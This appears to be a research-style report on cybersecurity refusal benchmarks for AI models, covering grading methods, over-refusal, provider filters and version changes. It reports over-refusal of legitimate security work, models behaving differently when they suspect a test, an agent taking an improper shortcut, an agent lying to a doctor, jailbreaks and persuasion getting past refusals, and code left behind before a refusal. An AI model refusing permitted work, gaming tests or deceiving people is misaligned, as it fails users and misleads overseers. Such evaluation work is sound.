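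According to Meta's *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, CyberSecEval uses a judge model to score responses to attack requests, but a keyword search to find refusals of borderline but harmless ones. This favors hedged answers on both measures. The judge may decide that a hedged answer to an attack request wouldn't help an attacker, and the keyword search may find no refusal in a hedged answer to a harmless request. A model that hedged on everything could therefore score close to the best on both measures without fully answering any request.

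A judge model reads the whole answer and applies written instructions, so it can recognise hedging if the instructions include a category for it. But its judgement can depend too much on tone. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine models designed to detect harmful content and reported that refusal-like wording can lead them to rate a harmful answer as harmless.

Judges may also favour answers from models like themselves. In the first CyberSecEval, both judges came from model families that were being tested. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade answers from eight models, including itself. A second judge, from Anthropic, graded some of the same answers and agreed on 60 of 64. Three security experts also reviewed 200 answers, with an emphasis on difficult cases, and confirmed all 200 grades after discussing them. The provider's filter sometimes blocked the judge, so a member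 of the research team graded those answers.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, recommend a panel of judges from different companies. They reviewed thirteen published sets of requests for malicious code and found that none reported Fleiss' kappa or a similar statistic for its refusal labels. Fleiss' kappa measures how much several graders agree beyond chance. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Two graders who each labelled a random 90% of answers as compliance would still agree on about 82% of all answers.

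Human experts can better judge whether a missing detail matters, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. When two experts in *CyberDualEval* rated the same proof of concept, they gave it the same rating 52.5% of the time. They agreed on whether it was lower or higher risk 82.4% of the time. In the other 17.6% of comparisons, one expert would have allowed a request that the other would have refused. Saebo and colleagues settled most of these disagreements by majority vote, so their test can mark a model wrong for a decision that one of three experienced professionals would have made.

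### Hedged answers and wrong answers

Suppose that two models each receive 100 allowed requests, with these invented results:

| Model | Refused | Limited | Answered in full | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% |
| B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 10% |

The false refusal rates are equal, but model B fully helps one third fewer people. If the researchers counted limited answers as refusals, B's rate would rise to 40%. That would probably be too harsh, because some of the 30 people may have needed only an explanation. Reporting all three numbers is fairest, but many studies reduce them to two.

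*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts answers into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For its two-way analysis, it merges the first two into "refused" and the last two into "complied". *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two measures that can score the same hedged answer in opposite ways. One counts safe partial compliance with a harmless request as a success, while the other, based on XSTest, counts a partial refusal as an error. Two models could both score 90% on the first measure even if one made four times as many errors on harmless requests as the other on the second.

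None of these categories shows whether an answer is correct. If the hospital analyst receives a proof of concept that doesn't work, they may wrongly conclude that the appointment system is safe. A grader who only reads the code can easily miss the fault, so Saebo and colleagues set up automatic checks for 401 of their 1,290 requests. For proofs of concept and exploits, they ran the model's code against vulnerable and patched versions of the software. The code passed only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one, which ruled out code that crashed both versions or used a different flaw.

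These checks separate willingness from ability. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 complied with an allowed request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8. Greater ability makes a model more dangerous when it complies with a harmful request, so Saebo and colleagues also report successes as a share of all allowed requests and of all harmful requests.

The checks also revealed 12 cases that the researchers had wrongly recorded as refusals, in which the model had left working code in its workspace before refusing. In all 12, the code was an exploit or a higher-risk proof of concept. A grader who looked only at how the exchange ended would have counted each case as a success for the safeguards.

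### From the test to ordinary use

Test requests can differ greatly from what people actually send. Researchers write borderline requests to provoke mistakes, so CodeLlama-70B's 70% refusal rate doesn't mean that it refused 70% of its users' security questions. Yang and colleagues used 150 forum questions, which are more natural than requests assembled from sentence fragments. But they chose equal numbers of benign, ambiguous and high-risk questions, so their overall rates don't describe ordinary traffic either.

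The same model can have different refusal rates on different mixes of requests. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test of thirteen programming models, which refused almost all requests to explain harmful software but far fewer requests to write it. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. A model that refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 50% of requests for code would refuse 86% of the requests in a test that was four-fifths explanations, and 59% in one that was four-fifths code. Young and Moody reviewed test sets that differ in this mix and range in size from 100 to 12,662 requests. They conclude that refusal rates from different sets aren't comparable.

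Many tests also consist of single requests, a limitation that Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged in the first CyberSecEval. Yang and colleagues found that the earlier part of a conversation can make a model more or less willing to answer the same request. A model can also work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that an agent may accept a harmful task at the first step and refuse partway through. Refusal rates were much higher over the whole task than at the first step. A test that stops after the first reply would therefore underestimate how often such agents refuse. But counting every late refusal as a success would ignore what the agent had already done.

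Filters make it hard to tell whether a test is measuring the model or the service around it. In *CyberDualEval*, 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals from closed models, or 99.5%, came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model. The researchers recorded such a switch as a refusal, although someone using Anthropic's app would usually get an answer from the other, weaker model. Filters can also affect results for open-weight models. All ten recorded refusals from MiMo V2.6 Pro came from a filter at the company that hosted it, which people who run the model on their own computers would never encounter. Bhatt and colleagues had warned in 2024 that closed models such as GPT-4 might have extra safeguards, so they weren't directly comparable with downloadable models. These refusal figures apply to a service at a particular time, and a provider can change its filter without changing the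 model.

Chance affects the results as well, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to the same models several times, with no earlier conversation, the answers differed 7.3% of the time in whether the model fully complied. The first CyberSecEval reduced this problem by collecting three answers per request, whereas *CyberDualEval* relied on one. Small tests add further uncertainty. Ten refusals in 100 requests are consistent with a true refusal rate of about 6% to 17%, so a model with 10 refusals isn't clearly better than one with 14.

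### When a model suspects a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside it. Some models can recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a possible test also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also describes experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. If suspecting a test makes models more cautious, tests will underestimate how often models help attackers and overestimate how often they refuse defenders.

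The size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined reasoning in which Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, had mentioned a test. The researchers had the model continue from that reasoning with and without the sentence about the test. In their cleanest comparison, mentioning a safety test raised the refusal rate by about 4 percentage points, while mentioning an ability test made no significant difference. They caution that removing one sentence can't fully isolate the cause, because the model often mentions the test again.

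Newer models may react more strongly when they are aware of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), cites Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it had made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices would have differed without that awareness, which readers need to know to interpret a refusal rate.

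peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a difference, though for cheating and not for refusals. In a task that offered an improper shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. When the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it shows that evidence from one version may not apply to the next.

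For cybersecurity requests, even the direction of the effect may vary between models. Saebo and colleagues added an introduction that described the request as part of a benchmark. Three of the five models they tested this way changed little, but Opus 5.5 complied with fewer allowed requests and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer harmful ones. Introductions that mentioned a class assignment or a client's penetration test moved each of these two models in the same direction as before, so the mention of a test may not have been the cause. Nearly all the refusals also came from filters, which may react to an introduction for reasons unrelated to whether the model suspects a test.

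Researchers often check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the Institute's tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring systems commonly rely on the same written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will find it harder to tell which refusals would also have happened in ordinary use.

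## How do models differ on the same requests?

Yang and colleagues compared models on the same 150 questions in a test called 3R-Bench. The questions came from Security StackExchange, a public forum about computer security. The team began with 66,443 records and removed duplicates and anything that wasn't a self-contained question from a person, which left 13,765. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, helped with this sorting. The team then picked 300 candidates for three security experts to review independently, and kept only the questions that all three agreed on.

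The final set has 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. Benign questions have a clear legitimate purpose. Ambiguous ones could help attackers or defenders, or leave it unclear whether the person has permission to do what they describe. High-risk questions ask for practical help that could lead directly to harm such as a break-in or stolen passwords.

Yang and colleagues put the questions to two models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three from Chinese companies. Each model received each question once, with no earlier conversation. The table shows the outcomes for 75 of the questions, 25 of each kind.

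| Model | Answered in full | Limited | Refused | Blocked by provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 57 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 11 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 26 | 0 | 10 |

The models hardly differed on benign questions. Together they fully answered 199 out of 200, compared with 144 out of 200 ambiguous questions and 102 out of 200 high-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gave less than a full answer to only three of its 75 questions, so it must have fully answered at least 22 of the 25 high-risk ones. Qwen3-Next must have fully answered at least 21 of them. Some of those answers may have done little harm, since people discuss the same questions openly on the forum.

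The stricter models restricted their help in different ways. When GPT-5.6 Luna held back, it mostly gave limited answers, while OpenAI's filters often blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from answering. MiniMax M2.5 tended either to comply or to refuse outright. Luna and Sol gave similar numbers of full answers, 49 and 44, but Luna gave at least some useful help on 74 of the 75 questions, compared with 55 for Sol.

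GPT-5.6 Terra never refused, yet it gave the fewest full answers of the eight models. MiniMax refused most often but still gave more full answers than Terra or Sol. *RefusalBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology, where nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave only partial help with at least a tenth of them.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating even the full results as a definitive ranking of companies. Their questions were all in English and came from one forum. They used each service with its default settings, and they couldn't see all the safeguards behind it. They also didn't check whether the answers would work.

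### How earlier turns change the answer

In ordinary use, many requests arrive partway through a conversation, so Yang and colleagues repeated the 50 ambiguous questions after earlier turns in which the model appeared to have refused or accepted the same request. The researchers, not the models, wrote these earlier turns. The table shows how many questions each model answered in full.

| Model | After an apparent refusal | Asked directly | After an apparent acceptance |
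|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 47 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 30 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 33 | 36 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| GLM-5 | 19 | 38 | 47 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 46 | 48 | 50 |
| All models | 57.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% |

An apparent refusal in the conversation history made every model less helpful. GLM-5 changed most, dropping from 38 full answers to 19. An apparent acceptance made seven of the eight models more helpful, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fewer full answers after either kind of history than when asked directly.

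An apparent refusal lowers compliance more reliably than an apparent acceptance raises it. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times with 20 questions and five of the models, compliance was 93.0% when the models were asked directly, 74.3% after an apparent refusal and 90.0% after an apparent acceptance. The drop after a refusal appeared again, but the rise after an acceptance didn't. Answers also became less consistent after a refusal. Identical repeats differed in whether the model fully complied 12.7% of the time, up from 7.3%.

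An apparent refusal had almost no effect on benign questions, and the model still fully answered 397 out of 400. The risk for defenders is therefore mainly in ambiguous requests. For example, if the model mistakenly refuses the hospital analyst's question about the appointment system, it may be less likely to help when the analyst asks again later in the same conversation, even though the question is no more dangerous.

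A smaller control test suggests that the models partly continue a pattern set earlier in the conversation. On 20 ambiguous questions, they complied 42% of the time after an apparent refusal, 68% after apparently accepting an unrelated request, and 77% after apparently accepting the same request.

Yang and colleagues also broke tasks into a series of smaller steps. Compliance on the 75 questions fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, even though each step can look harmless by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 67 full answers to 20, Claude Opus 4.6 from 72 to 37, and MiniMax from 46 to 15. Opus was the most compliant model when asked directly but ranked sixth in the stepwise test.

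Sol and Terra, by contrast, gave more full answers in the stepwise conversations than to the direct requests. Sol's rose from 44 to 59 and Terra's from 39 to 46. The providers blocked 29 direct requests across the two models but none in the stepwise conversations, so a change in the filters' behaviour may account for much of the increase.

Models may judge a task better when its steps appear together, which could explain the overall fall. In 57 of the 105 cases where a model switched from full compliance to refusal, its reply referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 replies that remained fully compliant. But the number of full answers to benign questions also fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200, so the models weren't just recognising harmful plans.

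The stepwise conversations ended with a request for another proof of concept, while the direct version was the original forum question, so some models may have reacted to the different request rather than to the steps. The fall is still unlikely to be due to chance, because a repeat with 20 questions and five models produced a larger one, from 78% to 39%.

### When the task is to produce working code

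Saebo and colleagues gave ten models real vulnerable software to work on and found much larger differences than on forum questions, which mostly call for written answers. Five of the seven closed models produced no proofs of concept or exploits because the model or its provider stopped every request, including those for the 157 proofs of concept that the experts had rated as lower risk. The three open-weight models almost never refused. Out of 1,290 requests each, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and the company hosting MiMo V2.6 Pro blocked ten.

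Even the five strict models differed on requests to find and explain a flaw. GPT-6 Astra declined only 5 of these 430 requests, while Claude Opus 5.5 and its filters declined just under half. A defender who needs a code review would notice this difference, but a test that included only proofs of concept and exploits would give both models the same result.

None of the models separated lower-risk proofs of concept from higher-risk ones well. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest, refusing 4% of the lower-risk requests and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk requests (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%). All of its refusals came from Anthropic's filters, which evidently responded to something other than how much the code would help an attacker.

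The study also shows that a comparison between models can depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 30 full answers to the ambiguous forum questions, and Terra gave 25. But when the task was to write proofs of concept, OpenAI's filters stopped Sol every time, while Terra refused only 41 out of 430 times. Someone who chose between them based on the forum questions could pick the wrong model for testing software.

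Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, found an even sharper contrast between two versions of the same tasks. They asked eight models from US companies to attack websites in 20 exercises, and ran each exercise five times. In one version, the target was a crude practice site that appeared under a real organisation's web address. Models could discover by investigating that the site was harmless, so the researchers counted refusals as mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%.

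The other version placed vulnerable pages within real websites in sensitive fields such as government and healthcare. The researchers wanted the models to refuse these tasks. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex Max 21%, but the other six models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these tasks, although it had refused all of the harmless exercises.

Jones and colleagues attribute these results to models judging a target by superficial signs instead of checking what it is. Models investigated the realistic site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, so its method is now more useful than its percentages. Using both kinds of site showed that Sonnet 4.5 was among the most cautious models on the practice site but among the least cautious on the realistic ones.

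A model that rarely refuses isn't necessarily useful. Nemotron Super 120B, an open-weight model from Nvidia, refused only 3% of the practice tasks, but it handled the software tools so badly that it scored 2% for usefulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely refused and used the tools well, scored 74%.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, has compared several Chinese open-weight models with American ones. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI then gave it with no such stated purpose.

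The second result is a better guide to what the model would do for a careful attacker, because an attacker has no reason to announce a malicious purpose. A developer could wrongly conclude from the first result that the model was safe. The second result is also good for a defender who needs an exploit for an authorised test.

CAISI tested the models under different conditions. It ran the American models with their providers' filters on, as the public would encounter them, and the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters. This is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker can get from an open-weight model, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Someone using Z.ai's own service might get different results.

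The safety nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Such frequent refusals also prevent researchers from measuring how much a model could help someone who got past its safeguards.

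CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, just before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The model completed the full 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of exploit development, it never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The institutes had turned off the filters on the American models in the comparison to measure their full ability. Members of the public would therefore have been able to get help from Kimi K3 more easily than from the American models, but that help would have been less powerful.

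Chinese models also differ from one another. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. In a separate evaluation of GLM-5.2, the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers. The two evaluations used different jailbreaks and requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that all Chinese models are equally easy to misuse.

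CAISI isn't neutral between American and Chinese companies. Its 2025 announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The finding that open-weight models readily help with exploits is still well supported, because Saebo and colleagues, who work at universities and a security company, found the same thing with newer models and a different test.

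### Chatbots asked for phishing emails

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* asked six chatbots for a simpler kind of attack example, emails that would deceive older people. Grok wrote one and added a warning not to use it in real life. ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused when the reporters made clear that they intended to defraud people. But all five wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion, according to the reprint in Carrier Management (2025).

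The reporters then worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, to send nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers. MediaPost reports that about 11% of the volunteers clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. These figures don't show which chatbot was most dangerous, because the reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, and each email drew too few clicks to compare them.

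The companies have since replaced the models behind these chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of how the chatbots would respond now. But they show why a comparison has to state how persistent the tester was. A reporter who stopped at the first refusal would have found a clear difference between Grok and the other five, but that difference largely disappeared after a little more effort.

### What might explain the differences

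Models differ partly because their providers have different policies. Anthropic intends to block exploit development on its Opus models by default, so when Opus 5.5 fails to write an exploit, its safeguards are working as intended. If a company has no such rule, a permissive model isn't necessarily the result of a training mistake. The reason is less clear when a provider blocks all proofs of concept. The provider may have decided that even the safest are too risky, or its filter may be unable to tell safer ones from riskier ones.

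Filters explain most of the gap between closed and open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' test, but they also make it impossible to see how the underlying model would have responded to the blocked requests. GPT-5.6 Sol fully answered 30 of the 40 ambiguous forum questions that weren't blocked (75%). Another ten were blocked and were probably more sensitive than average, so Sol might have fully answered a smaller share of them, but it's impossible to tell how many from the results.

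Training is a likely cause of the differences in style. OpenAI trains its models to give safe completions, which fits the large number of limited answers from Luna and Terra. Anthropic's two models gave hardly any. But GLM-5 also gave 18 limited answers, more than Sol, so we can't tell how a company trained its model from the style of its answers alone.

GLM-5.2's behaviour has at least two plausible explanations. Z.ai may have trained it mainly on openly malicious requests, so that it never learned to recognise a dangerous task worded neutrally. Or the company may have decided to allow exploit development for security professionals and refuse only people who state a harmful purpose. Both would produce the results CAISI observed, so an outsider would need Z.ai's policy or training data to distinguish between them.

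The way researchers run a model can also affect the results. Saebo and colleagues ran the Claude models in Anthropic's own agent software, the GPT models in OpenAI's, and the open-weight models in a third system. They also kept each provider's default for how much the model reasons before answering, which ranged from medium to maximum. This reflects how people would normally use each model, but it means the study compares whole products rather than models alone. Jones and colleagues ran all eight models in OpenAI's software, which removes the difference in software but may suit OpenAI's models better than the others.

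A more informative experiment would compare one model's responses to the same requests with its filters on and off. Outsiders usually can't turn off a provider's filters. CAISI did so, with the companies' cooperation, when it measured the abilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But it reported how their safeguards performed only with the filters on, so readers can't tell from its results how much of the restraint came from the models themselves.

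## How has behaviour changed between model versions?

Developers replace their models so often that comparisons soon go out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A hospital that relies on one version for its security work can't assume that the next one will answer the same requests.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same requests to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*). The share of a set of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% in March to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

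The study also showed how a test can exaggerate a change. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put easily removed formatting marks around its code and the test counted them as part of the program.

### Claude's responses to malicious coding requests

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and safety, with each major Claude model. Recent cards include a test of how models handle security requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming with Claude. The model should refuse 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. It should help with another 61 that are dual-use or harmless, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs each request ten times with its filters off, so the results reflect the model's own safety tuning.

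Each pair in the table shows the percentage of malicious requests that the model refused, followed by the percentage of permitted requests that it helped with successfully. The June figures come from the Sonnet 5 card, the July figures from the Opus 5 card, and the September figures from the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60 / 97.33 | – | – |
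| Mythos Preview | 96.21 / 89.16 | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24 / 94.84 | 89.42 / 99.82 | – |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25 / 99.64 | 90.25 / 99.64 | 90.7 / 99.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37 / 91.55 | 92.37 / 91.55 | 90.7 / 96.9 |
| Opus 5 | – | 89.00 / 99.82 | 83.6 / 99.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3 / 98.4 |

The safest comparisons are between models in the same column. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused about 16 more of every 100 malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 did, but helped with about 6 fewer of every 100 permitted ones.

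Mythos 5 refused fewer malicious requests than Mythos Preview, the restricted model it replaced. But it helped with almost every permitted request, while Mythos Preview had failed to help with about one in nine.

Sonnet became stricter and Mythos more permissive, but both became better at distinguishing requests for attack examples from requests for defensive advice. The refusal quality score from *CyberDualEval*, which is the sum of the two rates minus 1, rose from 0.74 to 0.84 for Sonnet and from 0.85 to 0.90 for Mythos.

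The next two updates made almost no difference on this test. Opus 5 scored within half a point of Opus 4.8 on malicious requests and the same on permitted ones. Mythos 5.1 scored less than a point below Mythos 5 on both. These differences are too small to be meaningful. The test has 61 requests of each kind, so the score shifts by 1.6 points if one version always refuses a single request and the next always answers it.

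### One model, two scores

The table also shows the same model getting different scores in different months. Opus 4.8 refused 95% of malicious requests according to the June card and 89% according to the July card. In July, Anthropic reported Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 side by side, and their refusal rates differed by 0.4 points. Comparing Opus 4.8's June score with Opus 5's September score would instead suggest that refusals fell by almost 12 points between the two versions.

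Anthropic attributes such discrepancies to "evaluation updates" but doesn't describe the updates. It may have replaced some requests, changed the grader, or done both. No simple correction would convert the July scores into September ones, because the scores changed by different amounts and in different directions. On malicious requests, Opus 5 lost 5 points while Mythos 5 gained half a point. On permitted requests, Sonnet 5 gained 5 points while the other two models' scores barely changed.

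The number of runs behind each score may also have changed. Every September percentage corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 610, but none of the July percentages does, so Anthropic probably left some runs out of the July scores. The July column may also mix old and new methods. The July scores for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 match their June scores to the second decimal place, which suggests Anthropic copied them and rescored only Opus 4.8.

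These revisions weaken the case that Sonnet 5 over-refuses. In September, it helped with 96.9% of permitted requests, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6's 97.33% in June. Anthropic didn't rescore Sonnet 4.6, so the cards don't show whether the gap between them would remain under the new method. The finding that Sonnet 5 refuses more malicious requests is better supported. It led Sonnet 4.6 by 16 points, and its score changed by less than 2 points when Anthropic revised the test.

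### When can two versions be compared?

Researchers can attribute a difference between two versions' scores to the models only if the rest of the test stays the same. They need to use the same requests, grader, grading instructions, filters, surrounding software and amount of reasoning. They also need to run each request enough times to average out chance.

A comparison of model versions must also keep the system prompt constant. These standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's request, can affect its response more than the version does. Anthropic gave its models harmful requests from 16 policy areas, of which cybersecurity is only a part. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time with the one from Anthropic's chat service. The system prompt therefore made a difference of nearly 5 percentage points, while the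 five models that Anthropic tested without one were less than 2.5 points apart.

On the same test, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 96.94% and 97.09%, even though they are the same model and Anthropic tested both without a system prompt or filters. A similarly small gain between versions could also be due to chance.

Filters outside the model can make two identical models perform differently. On Terminal-Bench, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The cybersecurity filters lowered Fable 5.1's score by interrupting ordinary work.

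Users can easily mistake a new filter for a worse model. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, many complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside tester found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A filter can also hide a real change in a model's hacking ability. In Anthropic's test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the share of attempts that produced a full working exploit rose from 88.4% for Mythos 5 to 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. Fable users, and anyone testing only Fable, would not have seen this improvement, because Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both pass such requests to the much weaker Opus 4.8.

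### How Anthropic's filters changed in 2026

The model's own safety tuning now causes very few false refusals of simple requests. In late 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Cybersecurity was one of the three subjects where these refusals were most common. These figures aren't directly comparable with later ones because Anthropic kept revising its tests, adding harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests for Opus 4.6. The 2026 rates were also low, though, falling from 0.35% for Opus 4.8 to 0.09% for Opus 5, and Mythos 5.1 refused none. The changes that security workers noticed in 2026 therefore probably came mostly from the filters.

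| Date in 2026 | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anthropic launched it with a wide safety margin |
| By 1 July | Fable 5 | It returned with an extra classifier |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | The filters allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | The same searches were allowed, with fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 at launch |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 |
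| 30 November | New frontier models | Anthropic paused their general release |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the first filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The filters probably became stricter still in early July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the extra classifier blocks the technique that led to the suspension in over 99% of cases, and that Anthropic accepted that it would flag more harmless programming.

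### Source code and finished programs

With Opus 5, Anthropic changed the policy itself. Any user can use Opus 5 to search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. Its filters still block the same search in a compiled binary, the finished program that a computer runs. Anthropic argues that finding flaws in source code is a normal part of writing secure software, while attackers more often work from binaries because they don't have the source.

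Treating source code and binaries differently is more precise than blocking all searches for vulnerabilities, but it is only a rough guide to who is asking. Attackers can also download the source code of open-source software. A hospital that bought its appointment system from a supplier may have only the binary, so the filters could block an analyst who wants to check it. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in binaries.

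Opus 5's classifiers caught a far larger share of harmful cybersecurity requests than those of earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and almost as large a share as Fable 5's. The filter for attacks was therefore more permissive for users who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 but stricter for those who moved from Opus 4.8, although Anthropic expected the latter to find ordinary defensive programming much the same.

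Fable 5.1 then adopted the same rule on source code. To measure mistaken blocks, Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity work people had done with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each model's filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic tested every filter on the same sessions, so this comparison is more reliable than one between block rates from different months. However, it depends on how the language model classified the sessions.

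Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code at about the same rate. Fable 5.1 blocked more defensive programming than Opus 5 because it had a wider safety margin. A defender could therefore get more false refusals from Fable 5.1, even though the two models had nearly the same rules.

The more permissive filters don't seem to have made Fable 5.1 much easier to misuse. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits and obtained none from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got one with the help of a weaker model, which supplied the critical attack steps. Another outside company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic's own test of harmful requests is less informative because Fable 5.1's classifiers had already reached the top of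 the test's scale, so it can't show whether they have improved further.

### Fewer blocks, then a pause

Fable 5.2 brought the largest published reduction in blocks between two Fable versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

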